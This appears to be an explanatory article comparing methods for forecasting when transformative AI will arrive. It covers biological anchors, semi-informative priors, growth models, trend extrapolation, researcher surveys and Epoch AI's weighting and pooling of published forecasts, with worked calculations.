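# Comparing independent forecasting methods to estimate when transformative AI will arrive

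## What is being forecast, and why several methods are used

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. For well over a decade, researchers, grantmakers and professional forecasters have tried to estimate when it will arrive. Some compare the computing power available to AI developers with that of the human brain. Others consider how long AI research has gone on without producing TAI, extrapolate from long-run economic growth or from trends in AI performance, or ask AI researchers. A few compare the answers from these methods and try to reach a single judgment.

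Forecasters use several methods because nobody can check any single one. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy institute RAND, points out (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain, by contrast, learns the next day whether it rained, and a few hundred such forecasts show how good the forecaster is. Success on short-range questions is a poor substitute for a track record. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as people who expected it later.

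Each method also relies on an assumption that, if wrong, could invalidate its forecast however careful the rest of the model is. A forecast from brain computation assumes that matching the brain's computation is enough for general intelligence, which, as Sarma and colleagues note, nobody has demonstrated. Trend extrapolation fails if the trend breaks. Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint on the largest survey of AI researchers to that date, concludes that there are no established methods for making these judgments well, so "we must combine various noisy methods". Combining methods helps more when their faults differ.

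### TAI, AGI and HLMI

Forecasters don't all mean the same event. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016), who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, under which AI could qualify in several ways. AI systems could be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then causes such a transition. They could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or over half its wages. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself. Karnofsky deliberately allowed a system to qualify even if it lacked many human abilities. His colleague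 Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what AI systems can do. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses it for computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for the same cost or less. AGI in this sense could be a single system or a collection of narrower systems that together cover these tasks.

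The large surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to mean that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical tasks, so HLMI is a higher bar than Davidson's AGI. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom used the same term for a lower bar, a machine that matches or outperforms a typical person in most professions.

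The wording of the question can shift forecasts by decades. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues put two versions of the question to different random subsets of the same pool of researchers. One group of 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI. Another group of 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

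The 69-year gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they do not know the cause of the gap and that it may be a framing effect. They suggest some possible causes. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years. Framing affected answers to the HLMI question too. People who gave a year for a fixed probability reached 50% in 17 years, while people who gave a probability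 for a fixed year reached it in 34.

The definitions have not settled since. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined AGI as a commercial system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a median year of 2050, which together imply about a 40% chance by 2050. In a survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast was 2030 for "HLMI", defined there as AI better than humans at every cognitive task, excluding physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached their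 very low probability partly because they used a demanding definition, which required AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The forecasters differ too, so the definitions explain only some of the spread.

Sarma and colleagues suggest asking whether a forecast is about when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, or when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both turn out right. Likewise, two methods that both give 2050 may be forecasting different events.

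### Inside and outside views

The methods also differ in the evidence they use. Forecasters who take the inside view work from the details of the case, such as how much computation a capable system needs, how fast hardware gets cheaper, and how quickly algorithms improve. Those who take the outside view deliberately ignore most of these details and work from base rates, asking how often comparable things have happened and how long they took.

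The choice of method greatly changes the estimated date. Epoch AI's January 2023 review of published forecasts gave a median of 2052 for the best-known inside-view model, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, and a median after 2100 for Davidson's semi-informative priors, an outside-view model. Epoch AI explained that outside-view models assign substantial probability to arrival centuries from now, which probably corresponds to futures where AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Inside-view models extrapolate from inputs that people already understand.

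An inside-view forecast leaves out obstacles nobody has thought of. An outside-view forecast omits nearly everything known about current AI, and its result depends on which past cases the forecaster counts as comparable. Forecasters have no neutral way to choose between the two views in advance, which is a fairly strong reason to use both.

### Open Philanthropy's reports

Open Philanthropy needed a date because it was deciding how much money to put into reducing risks from advanced AI, and the decision depended partly on whether TAI might come within decades. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1%. He had looked at surveys and trends but found little to go on, since the people surveyed mostly seemed to be answering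 off the cuff. He based his view on many undocumented conversations, above all with three fairly junior researchers who were also friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Helen Toner later used the essay, in the first post of her Substack newsletter, to show how bold such a claim once was, noting that Karnofsky had spent 8,500 words defending a chance of just over 10%.

Outsiders could do little with undocumented conversations. Starting in 2020, Open Philanthropy published a set of long reports, each on one part of the question. It lists most of them in a guide to its staff's writings, where it cautions that it has no institutional view on AI. Joe Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computation it takes to match the brain, and Cotra (2020) used such estimates to ask when someone could afford to train a transformative model. Davidson wrote two reports in 2021, one on whether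 AI could cause explosive economic growth and one on what the history of AI research alone implies about AGI. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* extrapolated from the growth of the world economy over its whole history.

Karnofsky (2021), in *AI Timelines*, describes the programme as an attempt to find out whether the idea was wrong. He and his colleagues first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but could not state the case clearly enough for anyone to refute it, so they wrote it up and commissioned outside reviews. Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's report on growth, and academics working on probability and uncertainty reviewed Davidson's report on priors. Carlsmith's report predated the practice of publishing reviews, and drew on more than 20 conversations with experts. Roodman's paper and a report on the history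 of AI predictions had no outside review, though much of Roodman's analysis reappears in Davidson's growth report. By Karnofsky's account, some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but none found a report that contradicted a clear consensus. Karnofsky disclosed that he was co-CEO of the organisation at the time.

The same post, from September 2021, collects the results in a table. Its timing figures are below, with Karnofsky's own conclusion in the last row.

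| Forecasting angle | Event | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | HLMI | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | TAI | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | AGI | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Roodman's growth model | Growth above 30% a year | no probability | projected for 2043–2065 | no probability |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | TAI | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

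The survey row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which drew responses from 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted. Karnofsky noted that slightly different questions had produced much later estimates. When the survey asked about full automation of labour, the 50% point was 122 years away. The biological anchors row gives the date at which training a brain-sized model for the hardest human tasks becomes cheap enough that someone would probably do it. Davidson's semi-informative priors use only how long people had worked on AI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Roodman's model gives a date for explosive growth and does not include AI as such.

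Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that the table mixes several definitions. He thought this made the HLMI and AGI forecasts, if anything, too late for the research-automating AI he had in mind, because HLMI and AGI are at least as demanding. His own probabilities are close to those from the survey and biological anchors, and after 2036 they are far above those from the semi-informative priors. He gave no weights or formula for deriving them from the table's rows, so they are a judgment informed by the table.

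### Estimating a date and testing whether it is too strange

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) treats only the survey and biological anchors in his table as probability estimates for TAI. He files the other methods under "burden of proof", so the gap between the semi-informative priors and the estimates did not trouble him. A burden-of-proof method works out a starting probability for TAI, to see how good the more specific evidence must be. Karnofsky begins with the common reaction that TAI this century is too wild to believe, which he thinks usually contains a respectable argument. He compares it to doubting someone who says their start-up will be the next Google. Almost none of the huge number of start-ups become Google, so the founder starts from a low probability and has to explain what makes this one different.

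The harshest version of the objection treats this century as if it were picked at random. Karnofsky was defending a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important in history, but if there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, a random one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He replied that this century is visibly not a random one, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined, and AI research is less than a century old.

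Davidson's priors are based on how long people have been trying to build AGI. If they had tried and failed for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. But they have tried only since about 1956, so the coming decades will account for a large share of all the effort ever made. His best guesses sit within wide ranges of 1–18% by 2036, 3–25% by 2060 and 5–35% by 2100. Karnofsky called these lower than his own probabilities "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036 but understates the gap for 2060, where Davidson's best guess is 13% and Karnofsky's is 50%. Moving from 13% to 50% takes evidence that favours arrival by about seven to one, and the equivalent for 2100 is about eight to one. That is a substantial but not unusual amount, and detailed evidence about computing could plausibly provide it. The priors don't include such evidence, so a reader who trusts neither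 the survey nor biological anchors is left at 13% for 2060.

The growth models address a different objection, that TAI might mean growth of 100% a year or more when the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky found this objection reasonable and said it made him especially sceptical of dates as early as 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly sped up, and Roodman extrapolated that acceleration to get the range 2043–2065. He warned that his model cannot fully accommodate an event as sudden as the industrial revolution and that people should read its projection loosely. Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible. Karnofsky therefore used Roodman's dates to show that fast change has precedent, not as a main forecast for TAI.

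The history of AI forecasting also seems to give little support to the complaint that enthusiasts always think the breakthrough is near. The report on past predictions found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. This suggests a single period of excessive optimism, which is weak grounds for discounting every later forecast.

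Even the division between estimates and tests is less clean than it looks in the table. Two months later, Karnofsky (2021) wrote in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he valued Cotra's method for putting limits on the date. That leaves the survey as the only method in the table meant to pinpoint when TAI will arrive, and he had already noted signs that the researchers surveyed were not thinking very hard about the question.

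### Acting without a consensus

Karnofsky said that no expert consensus supported or contradicted his probabilities, because no field studies the question. It draws on neuroscience, growth economics, probability and the history of technology, and no credential covers all of these. He did not want to leave the question to AI researchers, which he compared to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since such companies have part of the picture but forecasting is a separate activity.

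In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky answered a sceptic who found the whole idea too wild and suspected self-delusion, especially because the people discussing it were so few and so similar. The sceptic didn't trust anyone's ability to judge such claims, and asked to hear about it again when hundreds or thousands of experts had criticised one another's work and reached the kind of agreement that exists on climate change. Karnofsky had felt most of this himself and agreed that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but he disagreed with waiting for that level of agreement.

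One of his reasons is that a field might take decades to form, and if TAI has a real chance of arriving within 15 years, the consensus could come too late to be of use. He argues that if greenhouse emissions had begun only recently and climate science did not yet exist, it would be a mistake to wait for the science to mature before doing anything. He also thinks that giving the idea attention is the best way to find any flaw in it, since serious critics rarely bother with an idea nobody takes seriously. Finally, he objects to the general rule of ignoring every claim that lacks a robust consensus, because someone who follows it will never be early to any important idea, including those that turn out to be true.

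These arguments support acting on a modest probability, which may be all that matters to a grantmaker, since a 10% chance of something this large can justify spending money on it. They do not support the particular figures. The argument from time even depends on one of them, because waiting does much harm only if TAI has a fair chance of coming soon. The argument from criticism is easier to test. If it is right, objections will turn up once the reports are public, and readers can check what the critics found.

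## How each method arrives at a date

Each of the five methods comes with a long argument, but the date it produces usually depends mostly on one or two inputs. A critic who wants to test one of these forecasts has to know which inputs those are.

### Biological anchors

To estimate when someone could afford to train a transformative model, Cotra first needed to know how much computation the training would take. Nobody knows, so she used several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second was probably enough to match the brain, which comes to 10^24 operations over a billion seconds, or about 30 years. A far higher anchor is all the computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution, since evolution eventually produced human intelligence. The anchors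 in between assume a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as the brain. They differ in the length of the tasks the network must learn, from seconds to years. Longer tasks raise the requirement because the network must perform more computation before there is feedback on whether it succeeded.

The possible requirements run from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into one probability distribution. She then compared it with the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. It grows because developers spend more, hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. If it grows at a constant rate, the wait is simple to calculate:

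years to wait = log(required compute ÷ current compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

This example uses figures from Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The most advanced model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10^23 operations to train, which left a gap of roughly twelve factors of ten. Under Cotra's assumptions, effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 21.6 years (12 divided by 0.556, the base-10 logarithm of 3.6), which gives 2042. Cotra's own median was about ten years later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it took up a noticeable share of the economy.

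The choice of anchor affects the date less than it seems to. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a requirement ten times higher adds only 1.8 years, so the range from 10^24 to 10^52 covers about fifty years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the estimate.

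The growth rate matters much more. Doubling the yearly factor to 7.2 cuts the wait from 21.6 years to 14. The requirement would have to fall more than ten-thousandfold to have the same effect. Yet Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 result halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers can't optimise for that goal as directly as for a narrow benchmark. She also used single values for some of the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this made the model overconfident, because these rates are uncertain and change over time.

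### Semi-informative priors

In his report on priors, Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and since then had received only yearly figures on the inputs to AI research and the news that AGI had not arrived. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. The report contains no estimate of how much computation AGI needs.

He started from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown chance of success. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each year counts as a trial and the first n trials have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n+2). Applied to AGI, this gives a 20% chance by 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) shows that the rule has absurd consequences. It implies that the people at the 1956 Dartmouth conference,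 where AI research is usually said to have begun, should have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten.

Davidson's remedy was to choose the chance of success on the first trial himself. If this first-trial probability is 1/X, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n+X), and the chance of failure is (n+X−1)/(n+X). Multiplying the chances of failure for m trials in a row cancels nearly every term, which leaves:

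chance of success within m trials = 1 − (n+X−1)/(n+m+X−1)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 more years remained until the end of 2036. Laplace's rule sets X to 2, which gives a chance of success by then of 1 − 65/81, or 20%. Davidson's central value for X was 300, which gives 1 − 363/379, or 4%.

The formula assumes one "virtual success", a setting that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the probability of success on the first trial is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson preferred one and found that other reasonable choices made little difference.

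The first-trial probability matters most. He chose it by looking at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and technologies that transformed work and society. He favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100, which give about a 1% and a 9% chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 years of failure have little influence, since they lower a yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/364. Within this framework, a probability much below 5% requires having expected, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

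Counting trials by calendar year also leaves out how much work is done each year. So Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the computation behind the largest AI system. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of effort that AGI requires. A tenfold rise in computation then counts as about 230 trials, however long it takes. Because both inputs were growing fast, this method counts many trials before 2036, which raises the probability of AGI by then.

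| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his final estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each version had predicted the failure to build AGI so far. Even without that adjustment, weighting the three probabilities of 4%, 8% and 15% at 30% each gives about 8%, his central figure for 2036. He set the initial weights by intuition and encouraged readers to enter their own.

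### Economic growth models

The growth models extrapolate from past economic growth. For most of history, a larger economy could feed more people, more people had more ideas, and better technology raised output again. This feedback makes growth speed up as the economy gets bigger. Suppose the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings would fit within 2,000 years and output would become infinite on a particular date. That can't happen, so the date is best read as the time by which growth has become extremely fast or the pattern has broken.

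Roodman fitted a more flexible version of this curve, with random shocks, to estimates of world output going back thousands of years. The crucial quantity is how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If it doesn't respond at all, growth stays exponential and the model produces no date.

The feedback weakened when richer families began having fewer children, because extra output no longer led to more people. In his growth report, Davidson considers whether AI could restore it. Extra output would pay for more computers, AI systems running on them would do research, and the resulting technology would raise output further. He calls growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

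Economists have several objections. Growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady for more than a century, even though the number of researchers has risen enormously, which suggests that new ideas get harder to find. If they get harder to find fast enough, a growing AI workforce could do no more than keep growth steady. Bottlenecks could also limit growth. If half the time in a research project goes on experiments that can't be sped up, infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed. AI that could do every task would remove the bottleneck of human labour, but construction, energy and regulation could still slow growth. Roodman's extrapolation is also weaker because it relies on rough reconstructions of ancient output.

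Taking a date for TAI directly from either model would be misleading, and Karnofsky used them only to test plausibility. Davidson's model describes what could happen after AI replaces human workers, so the date of that replacement has to come from another method.

### Trend extrapolation

Trend extrapolation uses a measure of AI performance and its growth rate to estimate when the measure will reach a threshold that represents the arrival of transformative AI. One prominent measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 METR put the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes for 80% success.

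The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses such trends to predict an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo put the current doubling time of the horizon at 4 months and Eli Lifland put it at 4.5; both had previously used 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

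A horizon of about 3 hours must double 9.3 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. If each doubling takes 4 months, it gets there in June 2029 and reaches three working years around the end of 2029. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches one working year in mid-2028 and becomes infinite in 2029. Forecasters disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate like this, and by how much. In the group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also call it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

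They therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A speedup of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method tracks the speedup minus one. Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, this puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

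The threshold matters less here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by only about four months. The current speedup matters more, but estimates of it conflict. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With other inputs unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2029 if the speedup is 1.2 and in September 2027 if it is 4.

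The doubling time is hardly more certain. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually far above the company's trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5, partly in deference to other researchers. They suspect that the employees overestimate their own speedup, but a constant bias would affect the doubling time much less than the level. In November 2026, an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

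Both trends concern software. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, for which experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend persists, they expect AI to complete most such tasks at a minimally sufficient standard by 2030, with success rates of 88–97%. This progress is rapid and broad, but completing text-based tasks at a minimal standard is still well short of doing every job.

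### Surveys and forecasting panels

A survey bases its date on people's judgment rather than a model, so the result depends on who is asked and what they are asked. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 of them replied, a response rate of 15%. The organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk.

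These precautions can't remove every bias. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied less often than average and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and advises treating them as rough estimates.

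Each respondent gave three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The forecast is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Both the fitting and the averaging involve choices by the analyst. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labour, analysed them differently and got a median of 2073, between the two published medians. The wording of the question is still the most important input, since the published medians are 69 years apart.

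The 2023 survey's date for HLMI was already 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's. In December 2024, 1,580 researchers answered the next survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, sums up their view in its headline as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They answered before nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The experts' median forecast for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047. The panel was forecasting when most of its members will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

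Questions about the panel's future opinion are easy to misread. For an early report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030, and presented the answers as probabilities. But expecting 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" is not the same as giving rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute revised the report after critics pointed this out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

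The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which allows a direct comparison with trend extrapolation. When the spring survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon doubled every 4 to 4.5 months, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027. Either the panel expected the trend to slow sharply or many of its members were not extrapolating it.

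A survey's estimate also depends on who answers. In the survey of 2025 predictions that Epoch AI reviewed, half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Most said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and many thought advanced AI could end in disaster. They may have followed recent progress more closely than the average published researcher, or they may have become interested in AI because they already expected HLMI soon.

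## How the separate results are combined

For Epoch AI's 2023 review, eight staff members weighted ten published forecasts by how much they trusted each one. Epoch AI used these weights to derive two combined forecasts, with medians of 2089 and 2045. It published the weights along with the results, so anyone can recalculate the results and see what they depend on.

### Ten forecasts and their weights

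Five of the ten forecasts came from explicit models. All eight staff members gave most of their weight to two of these combined, biological anchors and Davidson's semi-informative priors. The other three models are less well known. One estimates when AGI will arrive from the number of major discoveries it still needs, assuming they keep coming at the steady rate seen since 1945. Another estimates when whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer, will be possible. The last estimates when the world economy will next jump to a faster kind of growth, based on how many times it doubled between past jumps.

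The remaining five were people's judgments: a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus, Samotsvety (a team of forecasters with strong records), and the personal forecasts of Cotra and Karnofsky. Epoch AI kept these separate because they are closer to all-things-considered forecasts, which may already take the models into account.

The staff estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Samotsvety received the highest average weight among the judgment-based forecasts, 0.40, mainly because most of the staff knew its work and trusted it based on its record on other questions. After the review first appeared, Samotsvety moved to a significantly earlier forecast, largely because its members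 had shifted from outside-view to inside-view models. Epoch AI then added the new figures to the review.

Many of the sources gave probabilities for only a few years, and the years differed between sources. Epoch AI therefore fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to each forecast and read the missing values off the curve. This can seriously misrepresent a forecaster's views. For Karnofsky, Epoch AI fitted the curve to his figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036. The resulting curve gives a 24% chance of transformative AI by 2030, although Karnofsky had said only "more than 10%" by 2036. Epoch AI warned that it expected the curve to miss important parts of what he believed.

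### Averaging probabilities or odds

For the models, Epoch AI used a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their probabilities. It justified this with a standard rule of probability:

P(TAI) = P(model 1 is right) × P(TAI if model 1 is right) + … + P(model 5 is right) × P(TAI if model 5 is right)

Each weight stands in for the chance that a model's assumptions are right.

For the judgments, it used the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% becomes 1.5. The method raises each forecaster's odds to the power of that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results and converts back to a probability. For arrival by 2050, with the forecasts in the order listed above except that Metaculus and Samotsvety carry weights of 0.23 and 0.40, the sum is:

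0.67^0.08 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.40 × 1.50^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 = 1.34

Odds of 1.34 equal a probability of 57%, which matches the published figure. Epoch AI justified the rule by saying that these forecasters had already weighed the evidence, so the task was to pool what they knew, following good forecasting practice. Some evidence supports the practice, though it comes from questions whose answers could be checked. When about 1,300 people forecast 69 geopolitical questions, a version of this average that pushes the result further towards 0% or 100% scored better than a plain average of probabilities.

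The two rules differ most when one forecast is extreme. Suppose two forecasts with equal weight give 50% and 1%. The linear pool gives 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.01%, the linear pool stays at about 25%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1%. The fall to 1% is reasonable if the second forecaster knows something that warrants such confidence. But if the 0.01% comes from a model that has an even chance of being wrong, and the other model is right whenever that one is wrong, the combined forecast should stay near 25%. So Epoch AI had a sensible reason to treat models and people differently.

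The choice hardly mattered for the judgments, because all five of their probabilities for 2050 lie between 40% and 63%. A weighted average of them also gives 57%. The 44-year gap between the two medians therefore comes mainly from the forecasts themselves. Epoch AI thought that most of the forecasters were probably taking an inside view based on recent progress, whereas the pool of models includes outside-view models that put a lot of probability on dates centuries away. Epoch AI did not merge the two groups, and it said that the weights did not necessarily reflect its staff's own all-things-considered timelines.

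### How much the weights matter

The models' combined figure for 2050 is easy to work out by hand from the average weights:

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% + 0.16 × 8% = about 29%

The published figure is 27% because Epoch AI averaged the fitted curves. Repeating the calculation with the weights of the two staff members who differed most gives very different answers.

| Model | Chance by 2050 | Average weight | Respondent 3 | Respondent 5 |
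|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Economic jumps | 8% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Steady discoveries | 8% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |
| **Weighted average** | | **29%** | **41%** | **16%** |

Respondents 3 and 5 weighted the same five models differently. Respondent 3's weights give a nearly 70% probability of transformative AI by 2100 and would put the median somewhere around the 2060s. Respondent 5's weights give 33% by 2100 and would put the median after that year. The published median of 2089 matches neither estimate because it is a compromise between colleagues who disagreed about whether to trust the inside or the outside view.

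For 2050, the weights affect the models' combined probability more than the method of combining them does. With the average weights, the geometric mean of odds gives 24% instead of 29%, a difference of 5 percentage points, while the two respondents' figures differ by 25 points. For 2100, both methods give 51%. Epoch AI cautioned that the combined dates were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method. This may fit the far future better, since the linear pool doesn't reach 90% until 3022. The weights matter much less for the judgments, where all eight respondents' figures for 2050 fall between 54% and 59%.

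In principle, forecasters should update the weights on their methods as evidence comes in. Davidson argues for this in his report for Coefficient Giving with the example of a red button. A coin toss has determined whether each press has an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the button is probably the 1% kind, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to about 14%. Someone who kept the original equal weights would still say 40.5%, and Davidson shows that such fixed weights lead to contradictory probabilities.

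Checking whether transformative AI has arrived by 2030 would probably do little to change the weights on Epoch AI's models, because they all put the chance of arrival by then between 1% and 8%. If it hasn't arrived, the average weight on biological anchors should fall from 50% to 49%. Other evidence, such as how fast computing and algorithms have improved, could change the weights much more, but someone has to judge how strongly it supports each model.

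### Whether the models are rivals

The rule behind the linear pool works only if exactly one of the five models is right. The weights add up to 1, which leaves no probability for the case where all five are wrong. A more awkward problem is that two of the models can both be right.

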